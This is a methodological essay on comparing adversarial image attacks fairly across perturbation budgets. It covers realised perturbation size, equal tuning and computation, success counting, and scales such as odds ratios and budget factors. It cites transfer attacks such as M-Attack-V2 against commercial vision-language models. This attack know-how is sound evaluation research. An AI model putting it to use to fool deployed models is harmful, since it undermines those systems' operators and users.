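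Dai and colleagues also modified each attack by adding a penalty on the largest pixel change. With MI-FGSM, an older attack that averages gradients over successive steps, the penalty cut the RMS change from about 11.5 to 8.6 on the 0–255 scale, while the success rate rose from 42.9% to 44.2%. In most of their tests, the largest change still equalled ε, with or without the penalty. They think the penalty leaves fewer pixels at the limit. Reporting ε, or even the realised ℓ∞ size, would not show this.

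*Adversarial Example Soups* (2024) describes a simpler way to get a similar effect, which is to average several adversarial versions of the same picture. The average transferred better than the usual single version and also scored better on four measures of picture quality, possibly because averaging cancels changes that vary from one version to the next.

### An attack that barely uses the limit

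AdvINN's objective discourages large changes to the picture, in addition to the limit set by the ℓ∞ budget. The objective combines making the model give the wrong answer with staying close to the original picture. The second part penalises squared differences between the original and altered pictures, with double weight on coarse patterns, and adds a small penalty on differences in another network's features.

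Chen and colleagues ran AdvINN as a white-box targeted attack against a ResNet50 classifier at three budgets. The target was the class with the lowest predicted probability.

| Budget ε | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FID (lower means closer to the originals) | 1.575 | 1.594 | 1.568 |
| Realised ℓ∞ size (0–255 scale) | 4.4 | 7.2 | 8.5 |

FID, which compares the features of two sets of pictures, hardly changes here. The largest pixel change only doubles while the budget quadruples, and at ε = 16 it is about half of what the budget allows. The 4.4 in the first column is over the limit of 4, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why.

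They conclude that AdvINN keeps a high success rate even under a stricter budget. That is true of the budgets they tried, but most of the tightening only ruled out changes larger than the attack was already making. If the largest value in an attack's preferred change to a picture is 3, any limit of 3 or more permits the same solution, so the success curve is flat over that range regardless of what happens below 3. Measuring how well AdvINN tolerates constraints would require testing it at ε = 2 or 1, where the limit would force larger cuts.

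The typical change may be much smaller than even the tightest budget. Chen and colleagues report an ℓ2 size at ε = 8 of 2.66 for AdvINN and 64.42 for PGD, a basic attack that repeatedly follows the gradient. The PGD figure can't be a plain ℓ2 size on the 0–1 scale, because PGD's reported maximum change is 0.04, which limits the ℓ2 size to about 16 on a 224-by-224 picture. If the figures are sums of squares instead, AdvINN's RMS change is about 1 on the 0–255 scale, so few pixels would come near a limit of 4.

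Chen and colleagues also ran only AdvINN at the three budgets. It succeeded 100% of the time at each, but other white-box attacks might have stayed near 100% as well. A more informative comparison would vary the weight on fooling the model, since this weight controls the size of AdvINN's changes more than ε does. Chen and colleagues varied it from 3 to 400 when they tested how well the altered pictures survived JPEG compression and other defences. PGD's pictures survived better than AdvINN's but had much worse FID scores, so keeping perturbations small made the attack less robust to these defences.

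Chen and colleagues' main comparison also shows why realised sizes are worth checking. They say all the attacks have a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, but the ℓ∞ sizes they report on ImageNet are 0.07 for C&W and AdvDrop and 0.10 for PerC-AL. On CIFAR-100, AdvDrop's is 0.61, about 20 times the stated budget. They explain that PerC-AL changes fewer pixels by larger amounts, which is a reasonable design but isn't consistent with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

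### Visibility at equal ε

The M-Attack-V2 study in which people picked the most perturbed pictures covered only four attacks. A separate team, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), evaluated 23 transfer attacks at 16/255 in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*. They found large differences in visibility on several image-quality measures and in a user study. According to Dai and colleagues' summary of the results, almost all the attacks were more visible than plain PGD.

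The team's earlier paper *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites evidence that perturbations with a larger ℓ2 norm tend to transfer better under the same ℓ∞ limit. Another of its earlier papers, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples* (2023), reports that attacks that transfer better also tend to be easier to see. Ranking attacks by success at equal ε can therefore favour those that make more visible changes.

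Dai and colleagues dispute that success and invisibility conflict. In their tests, PGD looked cleaner than stronger attacks at 16/255, but it succeeded only 32% of the time. The stronger attacks reached 32% at much smaller budgets, where their images scored better than PGD's. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend comparing visibility at the same success rate instead of at the same ε.

They have a good case, because an attacker who needs a certain success rate can lower ε until a strong attack just reaches it. Their results for attacks designed to be hard to see also support this. They compared attacks at a success rate of about 63% using LPIPS, which measures the distance between two pictures from a neural network's features, with lower values meaning a closer match. PS Attack, which uses a model of what people can notice, scored 0.320, while OPS, a strong general attack, scored 0.042 with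 their penalty added.

All of these measures are automatic, though, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the measures don't fully match human perception. Matching the attacks' success rates also doesn't show which attack works better at ε = 4.

Another idea is to give each picture its own budget, based on how much change it can hide. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) attributes this suggestion to earlier work that found norms to be a poor guide to perceived similarity. Individual budgets would account for a gravel path hiding more change than a clear sky. But one attack's changes could still be more visible than another's, even with the same picture and budget.

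### What to report beside ε

A researcher should measure the realised perturbation on the file that goes to the victim model by loading the saved picture, subtracting the original and calculating the mean, RMS and largest change, which correspond to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The report should give the formulas and the pixel scale, since the "ℓ2" columns for M-Attack-V2 and AdvINN clearly use different definitions.

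The report can average the mean and RMS changes over the test pictures, but it should give the maximum of the largest change over all pictures, because an average can stay below ε while some pictures exceed it. If any picture exceeds ε, the researcher should fix the attack and run it again, or at least project the picture back inside the limit before testing it.

The report should also include a perceptual distance, such as LPIPS, for each attack at each budget. A single measure chosen in advance is enough for a routine check. To claim that one attack is harder to see than another, the researcher needs several measures or, better, a test with people.

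The last item is a second comparison at equal realised size. The researcher lowers ε for the attack with the larger RMS change until the two attacks' RMS changes match, using the pilot pictures instead of the test set. The attack has to run again at the lower budget. Shrinking its finished perturbations would understate what it can do, because it never searched for the best change of that size. If it still outperforms the other attack, larger perturbations can't explain its advantage.

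Some attacks have no ε, so they can only be matched on another measure. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) gives an example using SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures. A conventional transfer attack from ResNet50 to DenseNet121 succeeded 15% of the time at 8/255, with an SSIM of 0.788. The new attack, which had no fixed pixel limit, succeeded 100% of the time with an SSIM of 0.781. At 16/255 the conventional attack reached 43%, but its SSIM fell to 0.603.

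The new attack is clearly better at equal SSIM, but it may have made much larger changes to a few pixels. Attacks with the same RMS change can also have very different LPIPS scores. The matched comparison should therefore report all the other measures, so readers can see which differences remain.

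## Giving each attack equal tuning and computation at every budget

Comparing two attacks at the same ε, measured in the same way, can still be unfair because each attack also has its own settings. Most gradient attacks are iterative. At each step, the program calculates a gradient, moves every pixel value a short distance in the direction that helps the attack, and pulls back any value that has changed by more than ε. Whoever runs the attack chooses the step length and the number of steps, and a choice that works well at one budget can work badly at another.

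### Why settings don't carry over between budgets

A step of 1 on the 0–255 scale is a sixteenth of the maximum change at ε = 16 and a quarter of it at ε = 4. If an attack starts from the original image and always moves each pixel value by exactly 1, a value can end up at 33 different levels at ε = 16 but only nine at ε = 4. A misleading gradient also does more harm at the smaller budget, because one wrong step moves a value by a quarter of the maximum change.

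Steps can also be too short. For a budget of 16, 300 steps of 0.25 are more than enough if each value keeps moving the same way, since they add up to 75. If the direction is random at every step, the typical distance after n steps of length α is α√n, which is 4.3 for 300 steps of 0.25 and 17.3 for 300 steps of 1. Real attacks fall between steady and random movement. Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack's gradients at successive steps have a similarity of almost zero, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, while M-Attack-V2's have a similarity of about 0.2. Short steps should therefore hurt M-Attack more than M-Attack-V2.

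*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) has the same problem at the large end of the range. It tests black-box attacks, which can't see inside the victim model, on ImageNet classifiers. Most of its transfer attacks take ten steps of 2/255, and the paper raises ε from 4/255 to 8/255 and 16/255 without changing anything else. Two steps are enough to reach the limit at ε = 4/255, but at ε = 16/255 it takes eight, so a pixel value can finish at the limit only if at least nine of its ten steps go in the same direction.

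Their own results suggest that ten steps were too few at ε = 16. With ten steps against an undefended ResNet50, MI-FGSM scored 88.8% and TI-FGSM, which blurs the gradients, scored 83.5%. With 50 steps they scored 93.8% and 93.5%, so most of the gap came from stopping early.

Making the step size a fixed fraction of ε is a simple and better default than using the same step at every budget, but it still assumes that the best fraction is the same at every budget. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, used 0.15ε for most experiments with iterative attacks such as BIM, which gives a step of 0.6 at ε = 4 and 2.4 at ε = 16.

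Other settings can depend on the budget too. TREMBA, one of the attacks in RobustBlack, searches for perturbations using a trained generator network. Djilani and colleagues list a training budget of 8/255 for the generator and an attack budget of 4/255. The winners of the 2017 NIPS contest changed the number of surrogate models depending on ε.

### How much the step size can matter

Zhao and colleagues tested four step sizes for M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on five commercial models, apparently all at their default budget of ε = 16. The averages below are taken across the five models.

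| Step (0–255 scale) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.275 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46% | 71% | 87% | 86% |
| M-Attack-V2, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 94% | 95% | 100% |
| M-Attack, average | 40% | 54% | 54% | 58% |
| M-Attack-V2, average | 79% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

On Gemini, M-Attack-V2 leads by 44 points at a step size of 0.25 and by 8 points at a step size of 1. Someone who ran both attacks at 0.25 could truthfully say the settings were identical, but would report a lead more than five times as large as someone who ran both at 1.

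Zhao and colleagues picked a step of 1.275 for their own attack, noting that it scored highest with that step on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are two of the models in their results. For the older attacks they used a step of 1 on most models, following the M-Attack paper. Both choices could favour the new attack. M-Attack-V2 averages 82% at either step, so the first choice made no difference on average. The second may have lowered M-Attack's average by about 4 points, but nearly all of that comes from GPT-6 Luna, where its success rate falls from 41% to 21% and then rises to 39% as the step grows. That dip looks more like noise than an effect of the step.

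The choice of step does not change the ranking. On all five models, M-Attack-V2 at its worst step beats M-Attack at its best, though on Grok 4.7 only by 98% to 96%.

These results don't show what happens at ε = 4, because the sweep only covers steps from 1.6% to 8% of a budget of 16. Zhao and colleagues don't mention retuning for smaller budgets. If they kept the same steps, M-Attack's step was 25% of the budget at ε = 4 and M-Attack-V2's was 32%. Either attack might do much better there with a shorter step. To cover the same fractions at ε = 4, a sweep would need steps from about 0.06 to 0.32.

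### A rule for tuning

Every attack should get the same number of tuning trials at every budget, on inputs and victim models that don't appear in the final test. A trial is one run of the attack over the tuning inputs with one complete choice of settings.

Running eight trials on 50 tuning pictures for each of two attacks at each of three budgets requires 2,400 attacked pictures. One trial should use the attack's recommended settings. The researcher can draw the settings for the other seven at random from ranges fixed beforehand, with the step size expressed as a fraction of ε.

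Each attack needs the same number of trials because the best of several noisy results is partly luck, just as it is when an author picks the budget last. If an attack succeeds half the time whatever its settings, the best of eight independent trials on 50 pictures will average about 10 percentage points too high, and the best of two about 4 points too high. Testing the chosen settings on fresh pictures removes this inflation, but an attack with more trials still has a better chance of having found good settings.

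New attacks tend to get far more tuning than old ones. On the commercial models, Zhao and colleagues varied M-Attack-V2's momentum, its number of crops, and the number and weight of its extra target pictures. They ran M-Attack with the settings from its own paper, which dealt with older models such as GPT-4o. This is normal practice, but it favours the newer attack even if nobody intends it to.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model and can reasonably tune on it, so only the tuning inputs have to be separate from the test inputs. In a transfer attack, tuning on the victim gives the attacker feedback it isn't supposed to have, so the researcher needs a stand-in model. Zhao and colleagues ran two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, on their own machines. A researcher could tune on models like these, provided they are then left out of the results. The best settings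 for a stand-in may not be the best for GPT-6 Astra, but a real attacker has the same problem.

Giving every attack the same number of trials penalises complicated attacks, because eight trials cover two settings much better than they cover six. But an attack that needs 50 trials at each budget before it works is less useful than one that needs two, and the comparison should reflect that. To find out what an attack could achieve with unlimited tuning, the researcher can raise the number of trials for every attack until the results stop improving.

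White-box comparisons can also include an attack without settings, which is a good baseline at every budget because nobody can undertune it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count badly tuned attacks among the frequent pitfalls in testing defences. They propose extensions of PGD that avoid failures caused by a poor step size, and combine them with other attacks into AutoAttack.

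### Counting computation

Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 with 100 steps beats M-Attack with 500 on all six of their main commercial models. Each step of M-Attack-V2 takes far more computation than a step of M-Attack, so running a fifth as many steps does not cut computation fivefold.

At each step, M-Attack takes one random crop of the picture and calculates a gradient from it. M-Attack-V2 takes ten crops and averages their gradients. Its 100 steps therefore need 1,000 gradient calculations on each surrogate model, against 500 for M-Attack's 500 steps. It also passes extra target pictures through the surrogates. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the total, in which a forward pass costs 1 unit and a backward pass 2:

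cost per step = K(3 + P) for M-Attack-V2, and 3 for M-Attack

Here K is the number of crops and P the number of extra target pictures. With the default K = 10 and P = 2, a step of M-Attack-V2 takes 50 units, compared with 3 for M-Attack. So 100 steps of M-Attack-V2 take 5,000 units, while 500 steps of M-Attack take 1,500. If the surrogates are the same, M-Attack-V2 does 3.3 times as much work in those 100 steps as M-Attack does in 500. When both attacks take 300 steps, as in the main comparison, it does almost 17 times as much.

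The measured running times look much closer, at 24.1 seconds per picture for M-Attack-V2 and 22.0 for M-Attack. Graphics cards can process several crops at once, so extra crops add less time than the formula implies. But Zhao and colleagues timed M-Attack-V2 with two crops instead of ten, and give no time for ten. Even with two crops, its success rate was 13 points higher than M-Attack's on Claude 3.7 and 6 points higher on GPT-4o. So the method does seem to gain something at nearly equal running time, at least on those older models.

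M-Attack would need about 1,700 steps to use as much computation as M-Attack-V2 uses in 100, or 5,000 to match 300. It might not improve at all beyond 500 steps, because its gradients are so inconsistent. If it didn't, that would be more convincing evidence for M-Attack-V2 than the comparison by number of steps.

The RobustBlack results show that the unit of cost can decide which attack wins. Djilani and colleagues list the number of model calls each attack makes per picture, and these are some of their success rates at ε = 16 against the undefended ResNet50:

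| Attack | Steps | Model calls | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 10 | 10 | 94.6% |
| VNI-FGSM | 10 | 60 | 96.9% |
| Admix | 10 | 150 | 98.3% |
| DI-FGSM | 50 | 50 | 99.2% |

DI-FGSM randomly resizes the picture before each gradient calculation. VNI-FGSM also samples five nearby pictures at each step, and Admix averages over 15 mixtures with other pictures. At ten steps each, Admix beats DI-FGSM by almost 4 points. With 50 steps, DI-FGSM scores slightly higher than ten-step Admix and uses a third as many gradient calculations. Admix also improves with more steps, reaching 99.4% at 50, but that takes 750 gradient calculations.

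Per-picture counts don't include preparation. LGV, another attack in RobustBlack, first trains the surrogate for five more epochs and saves 40 versions of it. Most of AnyAttack's computation happens in a pre-training stage, so Zhao and colleagues left AnyAttack out of their timing comparison. A researcher should report preparation separately, because the amount of preparation computation per picture depends on how many pictures the attacker alters.

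Evaluations also need to count calls to the victim model separately from calls to a surrogate. An attacker can run a surrogate a million times unnoticed, but calls to a commercial model cost money and may attract attention.

### Does more computation make up for a small budget?

An attack that fails at ε = 4 may only have needed more time. Djilani and colleagues checked this for two attacks that combine surrogates with feedback from the victim. BASES adjusts the weights on ten surrogate models according to the victim's outputs, and TREMBA uses the generator described above. The victim was a ResNet50 that its developers had hardened by training it on attacked pictures, a method called adversarial training.

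| | BASES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 4, standard computation | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| ε = 4, four times the computation | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| ε = 16, standard computation | 13.8% | 32.7% |
| ε = 16, twice the queries | 14.1% | 37.8% |

Quadrupling the computation at ε = 4 barely helped, while quadrupling ε raised BASES's success rate about fivefold and TREMBA's about ninefold. Against an undefended ResNet50, BASES reached 81% and TREMBA 90% at ε = 4 with standard computation. So lack of computation doesn't explain the attacks' poor results against the defended model at the small budget.

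TREMBA gained 5 points from doubling the queries at ε = 16, more than it gained from four times the computation at ε = 4. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of this doubling negligible, which is true for BASES but not for TREMBA. An attack can therefore benefit from extra computation at one budget and not at another, and the same computation limit may favor different attacks at different values of ε.

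Plotting success against computation, as well as against ε, helps show whether this matters. Dong and colleagues plot both, but they drew the computation curves at only one perturbation budget per dataset, such as 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. A comparison across budgets should include these curves at both the conservative and the aggressive budget. If the curves are still rising at the computation limit, the limit is too low to show what the attacks can do.

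Attacks should be free to stop before they reach the computation limit. BASES did slightly worse with four times as many steps on its surrogates, perhaps because the extra steps overfitted the perturbation to those models. Dong and colleagues suspect similar overfitting in BIM on ImageNet, and their transfer attacks took ten steps where the white-box versions took 20. The number of steps should therefore be tuned for transfer attacks. Some benchmarks already set only a maximum. AttackBench, for example, caps the queries per input.

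### Putting minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks on one curve

A minimum-norm attack gives the whole robustness curve in one run, but a fixed-budget attack such as BIM needs a run for each ε or a search for each input. Dong and colleagues used the search, running 20 steps of white-box BIM at each ε they tried. Narrowing a range of 0 to 32 to an eighth of a unit takes eight rounds, or 160 steps, while a grid of four budgets takes 80. The grid takes less computation and is simpler to check, but the search gives a smooth curve.

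A binary search also assumes that an attack which fails at one budget would fail at every smaller one. Suppose an attack works on a picture at ε = 3, fails at 8 and works at 16. After the failure at 8, the search tests only larger budgets, so it records a distance of more than 8. One-step attacks are especially prone to this because their only step can overshoot. That is probably why Dong and colleagues first tried a series of budgets for FGSM and then used a binary search.

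If a minimum-norm attack gets 1,000 steps and a fixed-budget attack gets 1,000 at each of four budgets, the fixed-budget attack uses 4,000 in total. For a claim about success at ε = 8, comparing them at 1,000 steps each is fair, because someone who only cares about that budget would run the fixed-budget attack once. The minimum-norm attack is at a disadvantage in that comparison, since it uses some of its steps to shrink changes that are already below 8. For a claim about which attack can draw the whole curve with the least computation, the total steps should match. The report should state both the steps per run and the total.

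Both attacks must also use the same norm, so C&W, an ℓ2 attack, can't be used for an ℓ∞ curve. Minimum-norm attacks are a poor choice for transfer tests because they stop at a change that only just fools the surrogate, and a small difference between the surrogate and the target model can make that change fail on the target. Dong and colleagues used only fixed-budget attacks for transfer.

### Carrying successes forward

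An altered picture that fools the model at ε = 4 is also a valid result at ε = 8. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 pictures at ε = 4 and on 50 at ε = 8, but three of the 20 are not among the 50. The attacker then has working results for 53 pictures at ε = 8. In a white-box test the attacker can check each result on the model and keep the ones that work, so the attack's success rate at ε = 8 is 53%. The researcher should count successes this way for every attack.

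Checking whether a transfer attack works requires trying it on the victim model, so carrying successes forward from smaller budgets gives the attacker two tries at ε = 8 and three at ε = 16. Chat models make this worse because they can answer the same question differently each time. If each try has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of two tries will succeed 51% of the time, without any improvement in the attack. Transfer results should count one try per picture at each budget, or the same stated number of tries for every attack.

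### Signs that an attack is not working

Carrying successes forward also hides mistakes, because the resulting curve can never fall. The raw results at each budget should come first.

FGSM's success rate can fall as ε rises. The SORA paper (2026) reports a model with 38.17% accuracy under FGSM at 3/255 and 91.33% at 5/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with ε, so at 5/255 it is at most 38.17%. FGSM takes a single step of length ε, and the longer step evidently lands past the region where the model makes errors. PGD takes many short steps and leaves the accuracy near zero at both budgets. Almost any new attack would look excellent at 5/255 if FGSM were the baseline.

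On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues found that accuracy under iterative white-box attacks fell to zero as the budget grew, as it should when an attack works. If the success curve of a minimum-norm attack levels off at, say, 90%, the attack found no successful change for the other 10% of inputs. The whole curve comes from one run, so raising ε won't turn those inputs into successes. They need more steps, a different starting point or a different loss.

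White-box attacks have access to more information about the model than black-box attacks, so they should do at least as well. Dong and colleagues found the opposite when they tested a defended CIFAR-10 model called ADP at 8/255. White-box BIM left it with 12.2% accuracy and DeepFool with 28.7%, while NATTACK, which uses only the model's output scores, left it with 2.4%. One possible reason is that the model's gradients are misleading. Another is that NATTACK may have used more computation, since it could make up to 20,000 queries while BIM took 20 steps at each ε. Running BIM for longer would help distinguish the two explanations.

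SGHA-Attack succeeded only 1% to 4% of the time in tests by Zhao and colleagues. They ran its official code, but disclosed that they used the code's fallback option because the attack's developers hadn't released some of the images it relies on. The fallback may explain the low scores, or the attack may simply be weak on the models they tested. Before putting such a low score in a table, a researcher should check that the attack reproduces a result from its own paper.

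Some faults only show up in the record of a single run. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes automatic checks for gradient attacks, and these are worth running at each budget:

- Are the gradients usable, or are they zero for many inputs?
- Was the loss still improving when the attack stopped? If so, it needs more steps.
- Did the attack find a successful picture along the way and then return a later one that fails? Saving every success fixes this. Long steps at a small ε make it more likely, because values keep jumping back and forth.
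- Does the attack still fail with no limit on ε? The very large budget in the pilot experiment already tests for this.

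## Reading the gap between two attacks at each budget

An experiment that gives two attacks the same budgets, tuning and computation produces a success rate for each attack at each ε. Looking for the widest gap between the two rates can mislead even when every rate is correct, because a constant advantage produces a wide gap at some budgets and a narrow one at others.

An invented example shows how. Suppose an attack's success rate depends on the budget like this:

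success(ε) = 1 / (1 + (m/ε)³)

Here m is the budget at which an attack succeeds half the time. Attack A has m = 8 and attack B has m = 12. B always needs exactly 1.5 times A's budget to reach the same success rate.

| | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 11.1% | 50.0% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| Attack B | 3.6% | 22.9% | 70.3% | 95.0% |
| Gap in percentage points | 7.5 | 27.1 | 18.6 | 3.5 |
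| A's success rate divided by B's | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.04 |
| B's failure rate divided by A's | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

A's advantage over B is the same at every budget, but these measures make it appear to vary. The gap in success rates is widest at ε = 8, which makes A look strongest there. The ratio of success rates makes A look like a specialist in tight budgets, since it succeeds three times as often as B at ε = 4. The ratio of failure rates suggests the opposite, because B fails three times as often as A at ε = 32. A wide gap at a middle budget, or a large ratio at a small one, therefore doesn't prove that an attack copes especially well with tight constraints. M-Attack-V2's average lead over M-Attack also rises and falls, peaking at ε = 8.

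### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

The gap shrinks when both attacks' success rates are near 0% or both are near 100%, because neither rate can go past those limits. In the example, the gap is widest at ε = 9.8, where A succeeds 65% of the time and B 35%.

An attack can reach the maximum error rate at a standard budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked several CIFAR-10 classifiers with PGD. An undefended model's error rate was 60% at 1/255, 99% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255, the usual budget for this dataset. A new attack could not achieve a higher error rate than PGD on that model at 8/255.

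A ceiling can also create the appearance of an effect. The attentional blink is people's tendency to miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. Some experiments found that a harder first target makes the blink worse, and others did not. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* points out that the curves for the different difficulties converged near 100% accuracy in every experiment that found the effect, and in none of the others.

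Avoiding the extremes only partly solves the problem. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) treats floors and ceilings as one case of a more general problem, that equal steps on one scale can be unequal on another. In its example of a 100 km car journey, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while driving at 70 instead of 60 saves about 14, although both changes add 10 km/h. Whether the two changes are equal depends on whether the driver cares about speed or time.

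The same applies to a claim that A leads B by more at one budget than at another. If A is ahead at both budgets and both attacks do better at the larger one, rescaling the success rates can often shrink, remove or reverse the difference between the leads. If the curves cross, so that A is ahead at one budget and B at the other, that remains true under any rescaling that preserves the order of success rates.

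In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan show that the choice of scale can reverse a comparison, using simulated data on a mentoring programme meant to stop employees quitting. Mentoring lowered the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The reduction was larger for on-site workers in percentage points but larger for remote workers in relative terms. They conclude that the right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should use percentage points.

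### Comparing the budgets needed for equal success

Reading the table down a column gives each attack's success at a fixed budget. On a graph with ε along the bottom, this is a vertical reading. A horizontal reading fixes the success rate instead and asks what budget each attack needs to reach it:

| Success rate to reach | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for attack A | 5.0 | 8.0 | 12.7 |
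| Budget for attack B | 7.6 | 12.0 | 19.0 |
| B's budget divided by A's | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last row, the budget factor, shows the constant advantage directly. A researcher can estimate it by interpolating between budgets in a grid. B succeeds 22.9% of the time at ε = 8 and 70.3% at ε = 16, so 50% is 57% of the way between those rates. Because the budgets double at each step, B's estimated budget for 50% success is 8 × 2^0.57, or 11.9, close to the true 12.

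The horizontal reading also involves a choice of scale. Subtracting A's budget from B's gives 2.5, 4.0 and 6.3, which makes the advantage look larger at high success rates. Dividing is usually better because a budget of zero means no change, so "1.5 times the budget" has a clear meaning.

Researchers who benchmark optimisation algorithms face a similar choice between fixing computation and fixing solution quality. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, prefer to fix quality. They argue that "seven times faster" is easy to interpret, while a solution with half the remaining error may be slightly harder or vastly harder to find. This argument applies only partly to attacks, because a success rate is already easy to interpret. Someone who wants to know how exposed a model is at ε = 8 needs the vertical reading, in which A fools it on 50% of inputs and B on 23%. The horizontal reading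 is better for checking whether A's advantage changes with the budget.

The budget factor also needs a rule for attacks that never reach the chosen success rate. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) makes the same point about algorithms that miss their target. If B reaches only 70% at the largest budget tested, 32, and A reaches 80% at 12.7, the budget factor at 80% is more than 2.5. The researcher should report it as "more than 2.5", because leaving B out would hide its worst result.

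### The odds ratio

Another way to remove the effect of the floor and ceiling is to compare odds, the number of successes per failure. A success rate of 50% gives odds of 1, and 20% gives odds of 0.25. In the example the odds work out as:

success / (1 − success) = (ε/m)³

Dividing A's odds of success by B's cancels ε, so the odds ratio is (12/8)³ = 1.5³ = 3.375 at every budget. At ε = 4, A has one success for every 8 failures and B has one for every 27. At ε = 16, A has 8 successes for every failure and B has about 2.37.

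The odds ratio can show differences that are not visible in the gap. In the tests by Risse and colleagues, the undefended model had a higher error rate than one trained with the MMR-UNIV defence, by 6 points at 1/255, 25 at 4/255 and 9 at 8/255. This gap rises and falls as in the invented example, but it is between two models under one attack. The odds ratio was only 1.3 at 1/255 and more than 20 at 4/255, so the difference between the models changed on this scale too. Part of that change may come from images that the models got wrong without any attack, which these error rates include.

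An odds ratio is hard to estimate when success rates are near 0% or 100%, because it then depends on a handful of inputs. At 100% success, it is undefined because there are no failures to divide by.

### What real tolerance of tight budgets looks like

A claim that an attack tolerates tight budgets should mean that its advantage grows as ε shrinks. Attack C is a variation on A that behaves this way. It also succeeds half the time at ε = 8, but the exponent in its formula is 2 instead of 3, so its success falls more slowly as the budget tightens. This is how it compares with B:

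| | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack C | 20.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Attack B | 3.6% | 22.9% | 70.3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16.4 | 27.1 | 9.7 |
| Odds ratio | 6.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Budget factor at B's success rate | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

As with A, the gap is widest at ε = 8, but the odds ratio and the budget factor both grow as ε shrinks. C needs a budget of only about 1.5 to match B's 3.6% at ε = 4. A grid that starts at 4 can't show this, so a claim about strength at the grid's smallest budget requires running the stronger attack at budgets below it.

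Both measures depend on assumptions about the curve. The formula in the example is a simple case of the log-logistic curve, which Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, describe as by far the most widely used model of how a response depends on a dose. The budget factor corresponds to what pharmacologists call relative potency. For log-logistic curves, it is constant only if both curves have the same slope and maximum. *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* calls this situation central but rare.

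Pharmacologists therefore check that two curves are parallel before summarising them with one number. In *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, a study of a cancer drug, the researchers estimated a single relative potency only where they had shown the curves to be parallel. Dinse and Umbach, in *Relative Potency Functions for Dose-Response Studies*, warn that wrongly treating relative potency as constant can distort conclusions, so they let it vary. A researcher comparing attacks can likewise report the budget factor at several success rates.

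A constant odds ratio requires a stronger assumption than a constant budget factor. The budget factor is constant if one curve is the other stretched along the ε axis. For the odds ratio to be constant as well, the curves generally have to be log-logistic with a maximum of 100%, which means that each doubling of ε multiplies the odds by the same number (8 for A and B). In the FRA-Attack sweep on commercial models, the odds rose 9.5-fold from ε = 4 to 8, 3.8-fold from 8 to 16 and 2.7-fold from 16 to 32, so this real curve flattens much faster than a log-logistic curve would.

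Suppose a rival attack had the same curve as FRA-Attack but needed 1.5 times the budget everywhere. The odds ratio between the two would be about 3.7 for ε from 4 to 8 and about 1.8 for ε from 16 to 32. FRA-Attack would look especially strong at small budgets, even though its advantage in budget was the same throughout. When the two measures disagree, the budget factor is the better measure.

Even if the budget factor really grows, we can't tell why from the growth alone. One attack may have a step size better suited to small budgets, or it may use more of the allowed perturbation as the budget shrinks. Repeating the comparison at equal realised perturbation would distinguish the second explanation from a better choice of perturbation direction.

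For white-box minimum-norm attacks, a researcher can skip the curves and compare the smallest successful changes picture by picture. If B needs 1.5 times A's change on easy and hard pictures alike, A's relative advantage is constant. The researcher should sort the pictures from easy to hard by the geometric mean of the two attacks' change sizes. Sorting by A's change alone would count a picture as easier whenever A happened to find an unusually small change, which would make A look better on the easy pictures.

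### What a large budget adds

Results at ε = 4 can't show how an attack would perform at a larger budget. Merck Manuals' *Dose-Response Relationships* separates three features of a drug's curve, each of which has a counterpart for attacks. Potency is the position of the curve along the dose axis, which corresponds to m. Slope is how quickly the response rises, and maximal efficacy is the greatest response the drug can produce at any dose. A test at one small budget can't separate these features, and a plateau becomes visible only at large budgets.

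Suppose two attacks each succeed on 10 of 100 inputs at ε = 4. At ε = 64, the first succeeds on all 100, while the second succeeds on 60 and gains nothing from a further increase. The larger budget removes all 90 of the first attack's failures. If the second attack still succeeds on its original 10 inputs, 40 of its 90 failures remain at any budget, so the tight constraint can't be the reason for them. The cause may be a search that gets stuck, or a surrogate model too different from the victim. Improving the second attack at small budgets may therefore require a different method from improving the first.

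The split between failures caused by the budget constraint and failures caused by the attack method is only approximate. A failure that disappears at a larger budget can still be due to a weak method, because a better attack might have succeeded on the same input with a smaller perturbation.

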